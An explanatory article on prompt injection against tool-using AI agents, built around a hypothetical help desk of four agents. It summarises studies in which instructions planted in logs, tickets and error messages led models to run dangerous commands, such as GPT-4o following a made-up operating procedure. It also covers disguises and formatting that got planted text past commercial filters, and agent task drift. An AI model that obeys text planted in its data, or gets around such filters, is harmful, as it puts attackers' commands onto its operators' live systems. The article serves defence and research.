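# Attack surfaces of tool-using AI agents: planted instructions, poisoned context and escalation between agents

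## How a tool-using agent works and why text can steer it

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model receives some text, chooses an action such as reading a file or sending an email, receives the result as more text, and continues until it has finished the task. Companies connect agents to their tickets, logs, mailboxes and customer records. People outside the company write much of this material, so an outsider can put text in a ticket that the model will read and may act on. Security researchers call the basic attack prompt injection. Its variants differ in where the attacker's text is stored, whose agent reads it, and what that agent has permission to do.

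The software around the model is called the harness. It builds the model's input, runs the tool calls the model requests, and enforces permissions, meaning what the surrounding systems allow an agent or a user to do. The model only produces text. To open a file, it writes a request, and the harness either opens the file or refuses.

### One run, step by step

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a run of such a loop with a sample conversation in which a programmer asks the agent to run a project's test suite.

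The harness first assembles the context, which is all the text the model gets at one step. For Codex, this includes general instructions for a coding agent, a list of tools with descriptions, a message about which folders and networks the agent may access, any standing instructions from the programmer's own files, the current directory, and finally the request. The model responds with a short remark and a tool call, in this case the command that starts the tests. The harness runs the command, and a test fails. The harness then appends the printed failure to the context and sends the whole context back to the model, which can call a tool to read the offending file. The loop ends when the model writes a message to the user without calling another tool.

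Each model call carries the entire conversation so far. Bolin notes that the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one, so a sentence that came in with a tool result at the third step is still there at the thirtieth. Codex compacts the conversation only when it grows past a set length, replacing the full history with a shorter version. In an early version of Codex, the model wrote a summary to replace the history.

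Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write one step of the loop as

$$a_t \sim f(\cdot \mid p, \mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}, M_t)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $p$ is the user's prompt, $\mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}$ is the trajectory (every earlier action and its result), and $M_t$ is memory that persists between tasks. The next action $a_t$ is a sample from a distribution that depends on all of these, so anyone who can write into one of them can shift the distribution. The formula has no separate slot for material that the model should read but not obey. This weakness resembles SQL injection, in which a database runs typed-in data as a command.

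### Message types and the instruction hierarchy

The model gets labeled messages instead of a separate slot. A system message holds the rules set by whoever provides or deploys the agent. A user message nominally holds what the user typed, and a tool message holds what a program returned. The model's own earlier output is labeled too. The provider's software then joins the messages into one long sequence, with special markers where each one begins.

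OpenAI's and Google's interfaces give tool output its own message or item, while Anthropic's puts it in a marked block inside a user message. He et al. sort these formats into three instruction levels, with "system-effective" at the top, followed by user and then tool. A tool result in Anthropic's format stays at the tool level even though it is inside a user message. OpenAI also has a developer role, for the company that builds a product on the model, which He et al. place in the top level.

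The levels matter because AI companies train models to treat them differently. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) defines the instruction hierarchy as the policy by which a model ranks system, developer, user and tool instructions when they conflict. OpenAI trained a version of it into GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2024, with three levels according to The Decoder. The newer method, described in OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), uses reinforcement learning, or training by reward. Each exercise pairs an instruction from a higher role, such as to answer only yes or no, with a message from a lower role that tries to make the model break it. A short script checks whether the answer followed the higher instruction. OpenAI deliberately kept the instructions very simple so that a wrong answer would show a wrong choice between instructions rather than a failure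 to understand them. Models trained this way tend to follow the hierarchy, but not always.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published guidelines for model behavior, gives tool output no authority by default, so the model should treat any instructions in it as information. The company's 2026 post on training instead ranks tools fourth in authority and has the model follow lower-ranked instructions wherever they do not conflict with higher-ranked ones. Read literally, the two disagree about whether a model should follow an instruction in a tool result that conflicts with nothing ranked higher. OpenAI presumably intends the *Model Spec*'s stricter rule, since the post refers to that document for its principles. Anthropic uses a related ranking that is explicitly not strict, according to He and colleagues.

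The stricter reading has a large exception, because users can delegate authority to a tool result, often without saying so. A programmer who asks for a new feature expects the agent to follow the conventions in the project's README file. OpenAI therefore asks the model to ignore instructions that plainly have nothing to do with the task, follow those that are clearly intended and low in risk, and ask the user when an instruction might be intended but could do serious damage. A file of agent instructions in the project folder deserves more trust than a stray text file among the downloads, and a random web page deserves none. This advice is sensible, and a useful agent probably needs it. However, it means that an attacker's text is part of the input the model uses to decide whether to treat that text as an instruction.

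A user label does not prove that a person typed the text either, because the label records only where the harness put it. Codex gives the user role to its own note about the current directory and to standing instructions it collects from files. He and colleagues found that a file named AGENTS.md enters at the user level in Codex but at the system-effective level in two other harnesses, Kimi and OpenCode.

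Instruction level also differs from permission. If a system message forbids sending email but the harness still provides an email tool, a model that does not follow the message can still send email. If the harness provides no email tool and no other route to a mail server, the agent cannot send email, whatever the messages contain.

### Subagents, memory and MCP

An agent can hand part of its job to another agent, usually called a subagent. The main agent describes the task in the argument of a tool call. The harness then starts a second run of a model with a fresh context, and the subagent works through its own loop and returns a report. As He and colleagues point out, the harness places the task description in the new context as a user message, although the main agent wrote it. OpenAI wants delegated work to stay within the scope the original user agreed to, including limits on tools, time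 and cost, and every subagent to obey a later order to stop. Its Model Spec suggests recording that scope in a structured form so that the platform can check and enforce it.

Memory is text that the harness saves during one task and puts back into the context of a later one. Siu and colleagues' running example is a cooking assistant that remembers a user's dietary restrictions so the user need not repeat them. Summaries of past conversations are another common kind of memory. When the agent later reads a saved entry, the conversation it came from may no longer be available, which removes the easiest way to check who supplied the content.

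The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024, has become a common way to connect tools. An MCP server is a program that offers a set of tools to any harness that supports the protocol. The tools that Codex users add usually come from MCP servers. In Bolin's example of a weather service, the tool's entry consists of a name, a one-line description and the parameters it accepts, and the harness sends that entry to the model along with everything else. Whoever runs the server therefore writes text that the model reads before it has called any tool. A server can also change its list of tools mid-conversation. Codex's sandbox for shell commands does not cover MCP tools, which have to enforce their own limits. A company that connects an outside MCP server is trusting its operator with both the tool descriptions and what the tools do.

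### A help desk with four agents

Take a company that sells bookkeeping software to small shops. Its help desk runs four agents.

| Agent | What it reads | Who can write that text | What it can do | Whose permissions it uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage agent | New tickets; shared case notes | Tickets: anyone, through a public web form. Case notes: staff and the triage agent | Label tickets, add case notes, pass tasks to the other three agents | Its own service account (a login for a program), limited to the ticket system and case notes |
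| Records agent | Customer records | Staff; customers, who can edit their own company name, address and a free-text billing remark | Read and edit customer records | The employee who opened the session; for delegated tasks, the support clerk on duty |
| Mail agent | Requests to write a message; incoming replies | Staff and the other agents; anyone who sends the help desk an email | Send email to any address | The support mailbox |
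| Operations agent | Server logs and error reports | The company's own programs, which copy in text from web requests; so, in effect, anyone who can reach the website | Run repair commands on the live servers | The on-call engineer |

The triage agent has the narrowest permissions and the most exposure to strangers. The operations agent has broader permissions and less exposure, but its exposure is easy to overlook because a company program writes every line of the server log. The line for a failed login may still contain the username that a stranger typed.

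Customer records raise a similar difficulty. Siu and colleagues divide sources into authenticated ones, such as a signed-in user, and unauthenticated ones, such as a recipe blog, and they class their cooking assistant's pantry database as authenticated. That works for a pantry, but the help desk's customer database belongs to the company and contains a billing remark that came from the customer. A single label for the whole database would be wrong for either the company's data or the customer's remark. A useful record of provenance (where a piece of content came from and who could have written it) therefore has to cover each field separately.

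A bakery owner signs in to her account and submits a harmless ticket through the form. She writes that her invoices still show her old address and gives the new one. She also reports that the button for exporting invoices has failed since yesterday.

The harness builds the triage agent's context. It puts the company's rules in the system message and the clerk's standing task, to sort each new ticket and get it resolved, in the user message. The model calls the tool that reads tickets, and the tool result contains the bakery owner's words and the account number that the ticket system recorded when she signed in.

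The triage agent labels the ticket and delegates the first half of it by writing one sentence that asks for a change of billing address on that account. The harness starts the records agent with this sentence as its user message. The records agent looks up the account, confirms that the number matches the one on the ticket, and changes the address with the clerk's permissions. It then reports back to the triage agent, which receives the report as another tool result.

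The export button problem goes to the operations agent, again as a user message. That agent searches yesterday's log and finds that the disk for temporary files is full. It clears the disk with the on-call engineer's permissions and runs one export to check. The mail agent then emails the bakery owner at the address on file. The triage agent saves a case note to check the temporary disk first when exports fail. It may read that note next week while working on another customer's ticket.

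Everything here went as the company would want, but a stranger's request still passed through four contexts, changed a record and led to a command on a live server. In three of those contexts, a message based on her words carried the user label.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person typing to the agent. Siu and colleagues describe a signed-in user who tells the agent to put the user's commands above the system's. In their example, a customer asks a service agent to disregard its instructions and explain how the company sets its prices. They distinguish this from a jailbreak, in which the user asks for something the model should refuse to everyone, such as a biological weapon. An internal auditor, by contrast, might have good reason to ask about the pricing method.

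In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions for the model in content that the model will read, and the agent's user never types them. *Not What You've Signed Up For* (Greshake et al., 2023) described this attack early on, when the usual target was a chat assistant with web search. Its central observation was that anyone who controls a page the model retrieves can use that page to give the model instructions. This also applies to agents with far more tools.

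A definition also has to leave the bakery owner alone. Her ticket did contain a request, it did come from outside, and the agents were right to act on it. Siu and colleagues make the same point with a recipe that tells the cook to bake at 350°F. An instruction in outside content is necessary for an indirect injection, they argue, but not sufficient. They require two conditions of the action $a_t$ that followed:

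$$\exists\, s \in \mathcal{L}(x) : s \notin S_{\mathrm{auth},t} \quad \text{and} \quad H_a(a_t, \mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}, o_0) = 0$$

$x$ is the text that served as the instruction for the action, and $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is the set of its sources. The first condition holds if at least one source is not authenticated. The second holds if the action does not serve the user's objective $o_0$, in which case $H_a$ is 0; otherwise $H_a$ is 1. The change of address served the clerk's task, so it fails the second condition. If a ticket got the help desk to email its customer list to a stranger, that action would meet both conditions. Both conditions concern an action the agent took, so the definition covers successful injections but not attempts in which the agent ignored the planted text.

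The hard cases depend on $H_a$, which is 1 if an action serves the user's task and 0 if it doesn't. Siu and colleagues imagine a recipe page that instructs a cooking assistant to use a particular one of the user's stored payment cards. They count this as a security violation because only the user should choose the card, but they also grant that paying for the ingredients serves the task. That makes $H_a$ 1, so by their own formula no injection has taken place. Their combined condition for a secure action likewise excuses the unauthenticated source. The inconsistency probably comes from judging the action too coarsely. Buying the ingredients serves the task, but letting a stranger choose the card may not, and a single 0 or 1 can miss that difference. Siu and colleagues do present these functions as ideals that real systems can only approximate.

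Suppose a help desk ticket from one account asks for a change of address on another. The clerk wants address changes made, but whether this one serves the clerk's purpose depends on who is entitled to ask for it. The wording of the ticket cannot settle that, but the account number that the ticket system recorded at sign-in can, if the harness passes it along and something checks it.

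## What distinguishes these attacks from attacks on conventional software

To break into a conventional help desk, an attacker usually needs a flaw in a program or somebody else's password. An attacker who works through the help desk's agents may need neither. The argument that agents open a new kind of attack path has four steps:

1. The model receives its instructions and the data it works on in one stream of text.
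2. Anyone who can write some of that data can therefore try to give the model instructions.
3. If the model complies, the harness carries out the action with valid credentials, such as the support clerk's login.
4. A control that checks each action separately therefore finds nothing wrong.

Most of this holds up, although the parts about credentials and controls depend on how a company builds its agents.

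### Testing the argument

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) describes a basic agent design in which software joins the developer's prompt and the data into one text for the model, so anyone who writes a bug report the agent reads can add instructions to that text. Message labels help only to the extent that the model has learned to follow them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) concludes that role labels and delimiters do not create a hard security boundary.

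Could better training create one? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, claim to prove that it cannot do so perfectly. They start from the fact that a model turns a given word into the same vector, or list of numbers, whether a developer or a stranger wrote it. They then ask how well an ideal observer could tell trusted from untrusted text by looking only at the model's internal representation $Z$. If both kinds are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

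$$P_e^{\star} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1 - \mathrm{TV}\big(P_{Z\mid \mathrm{trusted}},\, P_{Z\mid \mathrm{untrusted}}\big)\Big)$$

TV is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. Any overlap leaves some error. The distributions of initial vectors clearly overlap, since both kinds of text contain words like "the". In later layers, the model has combined each word with its position and surroundings, including the role markers, and Pant and colleagues assume that the distributions still overlap. That assumption is plausible, but a sceptic would dispute it.

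The paper's security property requires the model's decisions about tools and refusals to stay the same when someone re-encodes a text without changing its meaning. A model could satisfy this property and still be vulnerable to prompt injection, for example by obeying every planted instruction in every encoding. The more useful part of the paper may be its list of designs the theorem doesn't cover, which includes separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text and policy engines outside the model. Current models read trusted and untrusted text in a single stream, but a different design could change this.

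An attacker with write access can attempt an attack, but many attempts fail. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) ran a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in an agent's data. Each attempt paired a user's task with an attacker's goal, and it succeeded if the agent carried out the attacker's goal. With no defence in place, 19.0% of attempts succeeded in a simulated bank, 58.3% in a simulated Slack workspace and none in a suite of office tasks with email and calendars. In one of the office tasks, the user asked for a summary of a day's appointments, and a calendar entry told the agent to send out a security code. The model read the entry and listed the three appointments. Narisetty and colleagues think a weak model resists when the task only asks it to read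 and summarise, but is more vulnerable when the task already involves sending money or messages, because the planted action can build on those steps. The help desk's agents mostly have tasks that involve such actions.

When the model complies with a planted instruction, the harness uses whatever login the agent has. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* describes systems that are "working as designed" while taking steps a person would be unlikely to approve. That description fits agents with broad permissions, but older software has the same problem. In an ordinary SQL injection attack on a web application, the database receives the attacker's commands from the application's own valid account.

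Controls that check only identity and permission can miss these attacks. A mail server that checks only whether the sender has logged in and may send email will pass a message that an agent sent because of instructions in a stranger's ticket. The defence Progent also examines tool calls one at a time, but it compares each one with rules for the current task. In tests by Narisetty and colleagues, it cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%.

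Even a good check on single actions misses some harm that comes from a combination of actions. In an example from Siu and colleagues, an agent copies a sensitive file into a repository and later opens the repository to every user. Each action may serve the task, but together they expose the file.

### SQL injection and its cure

SQL is the language most business programs use to query databases. Suppose the help desk has a web page for finding customers by company name. A carelessly written program builds its query by pasting the typed name between two quotation marks in a line of SQL. If the name contains a quotation mark, the quoted part can end early, and the database reads the rest of the name as a command.

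Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the database a query with a blank where the name belongs, and the database works out the structure of the query before the program supplies the name. Whatever the name contains, the database can only compare it with other names.

*Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) explains that such remedies work for SQL because a well-defined parser processes the language, so syntax rules can determine what counts as a command. English has no such parser. The bakery owner's request to change the billing address is both information about a customer and an instruction, and the help desk wants its agents to treat it as both.

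In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against comparing prompt injection to SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C grants that the two look alike. He gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV telling the recruiter's system to approve it, so that data acts as an instruction. He worries that security professionals conclude from the resemblance that a similar fix must exist. A database handles instructions and data differently, so a fix can enforce that separation, but a language model only predicts the next token, or piece of text. In his view, training models to prefer the real instructions, marking the data and detecting attacks all try to impose the distinction on a technology that lacks it, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

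The point about tokens is slightly weaker than it seems, because a model that only predicts tokens can still learn to treat labelled text differently, as training on the instruction hierarchy shows. But an attacker can search for exceptions to that learned behaviour, whereas a correctly parameterised query has none, and this difference is enough to support his practical advice.

He recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a program that outsiders may always be able to trick into misusing its authority. The designer should assume the worst case, that an attacker can directly use the agent's tools, and should put the main limits in ordinary software that contains no language model. For the operations agent, the worst case is a visitor to the website running commands on the live servers.

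David C also cites a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, and Baibhav Bista. The rule is that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. This would remove the valid credentials from the attack, but it would also limit what the agents could do. Under a strict reading, the bakery owner's ticket could no longer have led them to clear a disk on the company's server, because she has no right to do so herself.

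He is also concerned because of the history of SQL injection. Researchers described it in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few had protected themselves. It became rare only after a decade of breaches led to better defaults. Companies are now building language models into most kinds of application, and he expects a similar wave of breaches if they don't plan for prompt injection.

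A single system can also have both flaws. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) describes chatbots that write their own SQL. A visitor makes a harmful request in plain language, the model turns it into SQL, and the chatbot's software runs it through an account with access to every table. Parameterised queries would offer little protection, because the model writes the structure of the query as well as the values. A database account with fewer permissions would limit the damage.

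### Restoring the separation outside the model

Narisetty and colleagues agree that the model cannot reliably separate instructions from data, but the history of SQL injection makes them more hopeful. They group prompt injection with SQL injection, cross-site scripting (in which a browser runs a stranger's text as part of a web page) and buffer overflows (in which data spills into memory that controls a program). In the older cases, structural protections that the attacker's input could not alter worked better than attempts to recognise hostile input. A fixed program can protect an agent in the same way by deciding which tool calls go ahead, regardless of how planted text has affected the model. The argument above would then apply only to badly built agents.

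This is the best objection to calling the problem incurable, but its supporters still have to show that the defence holds against an attacker who knows how it works. Narisetty and colleagues recall twelve earlier defences that worked in or on the model's text. Most had reported attack success rates near zero, but when researchers designed attacks against each one, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Most tests of controls outside the model have used fixed collections of attacks written before the controls existed.

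The labels also have to be right. If the clerk pastes a stranger's message into a request, the harness will record the clerk as the message's source. One system in the survey treats unlabeled text as trusted.

Some tasks require untrusted text to lead to an action, such as adding a meeting to a calendar because an email proposed it. Most of the help desk's work is of this kind. Existing systems ask the user to approve such actions, but people who see many approval requests stop reading them, and an attacker can try to deceive them too. Information can also leak indirectly. In CaMeL, one of the more thorough designs, an attacker could learn something from whether the system raised an error. Controls on tool calls also don't prevent a manager from reading and believing a false summary.

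Narisetty and colleagues did a limited test of attackers who know how a defense works. Progent uses a language model to write its rules and to widen them as a task proceeds, so they wrote planted text that presented the harmful action as a necessary step someone had already approved. They ran the whole study three times. Average attack success was 2.6%, below the 4.2% for the standard attack. The rate rose from 1.9% to 3.7% in the simulated bank but fell from 10.8% to 4.2% in the Slack workspace. They suspect that the disguise also made the text less persuasive to the agent, so the low average may reflect a weak attack.

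The protection reduced the share of user tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about fifteen times as many model calls per task. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds tools on this approach, but they acknowledge that testing one handmade attack on one weak model is not enough to draw firm conclusions.

### How the same action can be legitimate or a violation

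A control outside the model needs to know what to check. The framework that Siu and colleagues published in March 2026 answers that the action alone is never enough, because the verdict depends on its context. They write the context at step $t$ as

$$C_t = (p,\ \mathrm{Tr}_{t-1},\ M_t,\ E_t,\ S_{\mathrm{auth},t},\ G)$$

The model chooses its next action based on the user's prompt, the trajectory and the memory. $E_t$ is the state of the systems around the agent, such as how full a disk is, and $S_{\mathrm{auth},t}$ is the set of sources that are authenticated at time $t$. $G = (S, R)$ is the permission graph, where $S$ contains every source, including people, files, tools and the agent itself, and $R$ is the set of permitted pairs. At the help desk, $R$ includes (clerk, customer records) but not (bakery owner, florist's record). The agent has its own permissions, and Siu and colleagues call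 it a confused deputy when it uses one that its user lacks.

An action is secure if it meets four conditions:

- **Task alignment.** The user's objective $o_0$ is in $\mathcal{O}$, the set of objectives the agent may pursue, and the trajectory so far serves it, written $H_{\mathrm{Tr}} = 1$.
- **Action alignment.** The action itself serves the objective, so $H_a = 1$.
- **Source authorization.** The instructions behind the action came from authenticated sources, with an exception for outside content that serves the task.
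- **Data isolation.** For every source $s$ of the information in a tool call and every destination $s'$, the pair $(s, s')$ is in $R$. A mail agent that told the bakery owner the florist's balance would break this condition.

Suppose the on-call engineer asks the operations agent to free some disk space, and the agent issues a command that deletes every export file more than a day old. The action is legitimate because it serves a task that came from the engineer.

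On another day the engineer asks only for a report on recent errors. A stranger has typed an instruction into the username box of the login page, and the company's program has copied it into the log. The agent reads the log and issues the same command. Now $H_a = 0$ and the instruction came from an unauthenticated source, so the action is a violation. The server receives the same command under the same login both times, so a check on identity and permission cannot distinguish the two cases.

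A third version raises the same problem as the recipe page that chose the user's payment card. The engineer asks the agent to get exports working again, the disk really is full, and the stranger's text in the log proposes the same deletion. Deleting the files does serve the task, so $H_a = 1$. In the combined formula, the source condition reads

$$s \in S_{\mathrm{auth},t} \ \lor\ H_a(a_t, \mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}, o_0) = 1$$

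The formula already requires $H_a = 1$ separately, so this condition can never make an action fail on its own, and the deletion passes. One possible repair is to list the choices that only an authenticated source may make, such as which files to delete or which payment card to use.

The Computing Research Association (CRA, 2026) told the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that an agent's risk depends heavily on who is using it, for what purpose and in what context. It added that an autonomous agent's context is inherently unpredictable, so a company cannot specify in advance how every case should be judged.

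Siu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework relies on a function that identifies which inputs acted as instructions for an action, and that nobody can yet compute this function reliably for a neural network. They fitted the four conditions to attacks from 87 papers and do not claim that the list is complete. The framework also covers only one agent acting for one user, so it provides no rule for how much of the clerk's authority the triage agent may pass on to the operations agent.

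### Old flaws in a new place

Only some of the security problems facing companies that deploy agents involve planted text. NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* notes that some of the risks, such as faults in authentication, also affect other software. In its reply to NIST, Anthropic stresses what it considers new, including attack routes that it believes need new defences.

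Practitioners often classify risks using a list from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2025), which drew on more than 100 contributors to name ten main risks of agentic applications. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, link most of the categories to an incident. Planted instructions belong mainly under "agent goal hijack", while poisoned memory and insecure communication between agents have their own categories. The list also covers tool misuse, abuse of identity and privilege, the supply chain, unexpected code execution, cascading failures, misplaced human trust and "rogue agents". The categories overlap, so a hostile ticket that left a false case note and later caused a destructive command would fit at least three. This overlap is fine for a team looking for gaps in its product, but the list does not separate new flaws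 from old ones.

A simple way to distinguish these attacks from attacks on conventional software is to ask whether they would still work if an ordinary program replaced the model and made the same tool calls.

| Case | Does it work without a model? | Verdict | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-injection bug in an MCP server | Yes, for anyone who can send the server a request | Old flaw in a new place | Fix the server's code |
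| Stolen access token | Yes, the thief uses it directly | Old flaw in a new place | Revoke the token; use short-lived, narrow ones |
| Malicious software package | Yes, its code runs once a program loads it | Old flaw in a new place | Vet and isolate packages |
| Planted text that redirects an agent | No | New attack path | No complete fix; limit what the agent can do |
| Agent that misbehaves with no attacker | No | New problem, but not an attack | Limits, monitoring and better training |

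A command-injection bug arises when an MCP server inserts a tool's argument into a command that the operating system runs, much as a search page vulnerable to SQL injection inserts a name into a query. The agent adds a route to the bug, because the model may fill the argument with text from a stranger's ticket, but fixing the server closes that route along with all the others.

A token is a string that a program presents to prove it has logged in. A thief who has one can act with valid credentials without involving a model, so attacks that use valid credentials are not unique to agents. If planted text got an agent to reveal the token, the incident would be an injection followed by an ordinary theft, and the company would need to deal with both.

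The package case changes if the package also contains text aimed at the model, for instance in its documentation, because that text is a new kind of threat, unlike the code. Siu and colleagues discuss a related case in which an attacker has tampered with a shopping tool. The agent places a proper order, but the tool sends the goods to the attacker's address and returns a false confirmation. They expect the fault to show up as a trajectory that no longer serves the task. But a monitor reading the trajectory would find a normal order and a normal confirmation.

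Misbehaviour without an attacker is the hardest case to separate from injection. In a hypothetical example from Siu and colleagues, a cooking assistant asked only to buy ingredients adds a skillet to the cart because the recipe recommends a particular brand of pan. They call this task drift, since no outside source commanded the purchase. If the pan's manufacturer had paid for that line in the hope that shopping agents would act on it, the text and the purchase would be the same. Under their definition, this would be injection if the line served as the agent's instruction, and drift if the agent merely took the idea from it. Telling the two apart would require a function that nobody can yet compute.

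## Instructions planted in tickets, logs and error reports

An attacker who can write to a company's tickets or logs is more likely to reach an agent than a manufacturer that plants a line in an online recipe, because the company deployed its agents to read those records, while shopping agents may never visit the recipe page. Tickets, logs, alerts, error reports, emails and customer entries are all operational data, the records a business produces in its normal work.

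Companies want outsiders to supply much of this data. A help desk gets most of its tickets through a public form, and a server log is of little use for finding faults unless it records what visitors sent. Security logs exist to record what attackers do, as Pandey and Bhujang point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026). When an attacker probes a website for a flaw, the website logs the request, which can also contain instructions for any model that reads the log.

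Engineers designed these records for human readers. A log keeps a visitor's input word for word because someone may need the exact characters to reproduce a fault. The engineer who reads it knows she doesn't have to follow instructions in it, and she would probably notice a username that contained a paragraph of advice. But genuine error messages often contain advice too. A program that can't find a component may print the command that installs it, and running that command is often the right thing to do. A repair agent that treated every command in a log as hostile would miss some real fixes.

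The agent also reads this data to act on it. Clearing an error backlog, unlike summarising a web page, involves making changes to a server, and Narisetty and colleagues expected planted text to work better in this kind of task.

### From a failed request to the agent's context

Suppose the bookkeeping company's export page asks for a start date, and a stranger with a free trial account sends a sentence instead.

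1. The program tries to convert the sentence into a date and fails. It raises an exception, an internal error signal, with a message that quotes the value it could not convert.
2. The logging software writes a line containing the time, the severity, the name of the service and that message.
3. The next morning, the on-call engineer asks the operations agent why exports have been failing. The model calls the tool that searches the log.
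4. The harness adds the matching lines to the context as a tool result.

The program correctly refused the bad date and recorded why. According to *LogJack* (Shah, 2026), applications typically include the offending input when they log an error, so any user whose input causes an error can write to the log without access to the company's cloud account. The user's text may be separated from the program's only by quotation marks, which the user can also type.

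### Three questions about a field

To judge how dangerous a field is, ask who can write it, who reads it, and what the reader can do.

| Field | Who can write it | Who reads it | What the reader can do | Worst likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account number on a ticket | The ticket system, at sign-in | Triage agent | Label tickets, delegate tasks | Little; an outsider can't put a sentence there |
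| Billing remark | The customer | Records agent | Edit customer records as the clerk | Changes to other customers' records |
| Rejected date in the error log | Anyone with a trial account | Operations agent | Run commands on live servers | A stranger's command on a live server |
| The same rejected date | Anyone with a trial account | A model with no tools that writes a weekly report | Produce text | A false report |

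The third and fourth rows contain the same text from the same stranger, but the danger differs because the readers differ. A company can therefore reduce the danger without changing the log.

Each question is easy to answer too narrowly. "Who can write it" has to include people whose words a program copies. For example, strict validation keeps a sentence out of a database's date column but also sends it to the error log. "Who reads it" has to include later readers with more permissions than the first. An attack on ServiceNow's ticket agents relied on such a reader. "What the reader can do" has to include every tool in the run, because an agent with a harmless tool for reading logs may also have one that runs commands.

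### Agents that repair cloud systems

LogJack tests a setup much like the operations agent. Shah, who works at Amazon but did the study independently, placed 42 records, including application logs, error reports and software build output, in real Amazon cloud services. Ten were harmless controls. The other 32 contained a planted command, usually presented as the known fix for a realistic fault. The commands would have widened someone's permissions, copied data out, changed settings or created new resources. Six would have let the attacker run any program.

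The agent had three tools for reading and two for running commands. The harness intercepted and classified every command without running it, and ended the trial at the first dangerous one. Shah tested eight models with three system prompts. The "active" prompt asked the agent to investigate and fix problems, the "passive" one told it to report its findings and run no fixes, and the "encouraged" one told it to carry out any fix it identified. Each combination of model and prompt had 160 trials, five for each of the 32 attack records.

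Shah defines the hijack rate as the share of trials in which the first dangerous command matched the planted one verbatim, and the influence rate as the share with any dangerous command. The table gives both rates under the active prompt, how often the model issued a dangerous command on the harmless controls (50 trials per model), and the hijack rate under the passive prompt.

| Model | Hijack, active | Influence, active | Dangerous command on controls, active | Hijack, passive |
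|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |

The results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 show why the two rates need to be separated. It never ran a planted command as written, but in 31 of 160 trials it issued a different dangerous command, which it never did on the controls. The planted text probably changed its behaviour, although the attack records also describe different faults from the controls. Claude Opus 4.6's influence rate of 15.6% is slightly below its rate on harmless records, so it is no evidence that planted text made the model more dangerous overall.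 Its 8.8% rate of verbatim matches is much better evidence of an injection.

Shah calls the influence rate a lower bound because the harness stopped early, but this seems to be a mistake, since a trial stopped only after it had already counted toward that rate. Early stopping could have lowered the hijack rate, because a model that began with a dangerous command of its own was stopped before it could run the planted one.

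Some of the failures were odd. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised one record as suspicious and removed the address to which the record's command would have sent data, but ran the rest of the command, which changed a setting on a production system. Devstral justified a planted permissions change by saying that the resolution was documented in the logs. In all five trials, GPT-4o resisted a record that openly claimed to override the system, but it ran the command in all five when another record cited a made-up operating procedure.

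Under the active prompt, the commands that would have put the attacker's program on the machine worked on six of the eight models, including in 29 of 30 trials each for Llama and Gemini. They never worked on either Claude model. Encouragement raised the number of successful trials from 22 to 28 for GPT-4o but lowered it from 29 to 19 for Llama, and the study doesn't explain why.

The confidence intervals are probably too narrow. If none of $n$ independent trials succeeds, the upper end of a 95% interval for the true rate is

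$$1 - 0.025^{1/n}$$

For Sonnet's 160 trials, that gives 2.3%, the figure Shah reports. But the trials were five repeats of 32 records, and in the examples above all five repeats gave the same result. If that were true of every record, $n$ would be 32 and the limit would be 10.9%. One person also wrote all the records, and commands counted as dangerous if they matched a set of unvalidated text patterns. Shah ran the tests in April 2026, when GPT-4o was nearly two years old, so the table is a poor guide to the newest models.

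The passive prompt worked well for every model except Llama, which broke it in 30% of trials, because the prompt is only an instruction. Without the two command tools, no model could have run anything. Shah recommends limiting tools in this way and having a human approve changes.

Commercial prompt-injection filters gave little protection when Shah ran every tool result through them. Microsoft's detected one of the 32 attack records, Google's detected none, and Amazon's does not inspect tool results. The filters did detect the same planted text once Shah removed the log formatting around it. Shah reported the bypass to Google, which replied that its bounty programme does not cover such bypasses.

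LogJack counts commands, so it can't detect an agent that runs nothing but passes the planted fix to the engineer in its report.

### A model with no tools

Pandey and Bhujang studied that kind of harm in security operations, where analysts use language models to sort alerts. The attacker in their study has no login but can send traffic to the company's public services. The model can't run commands, but its output can mislead an analyst into thinking an attack is harmless.

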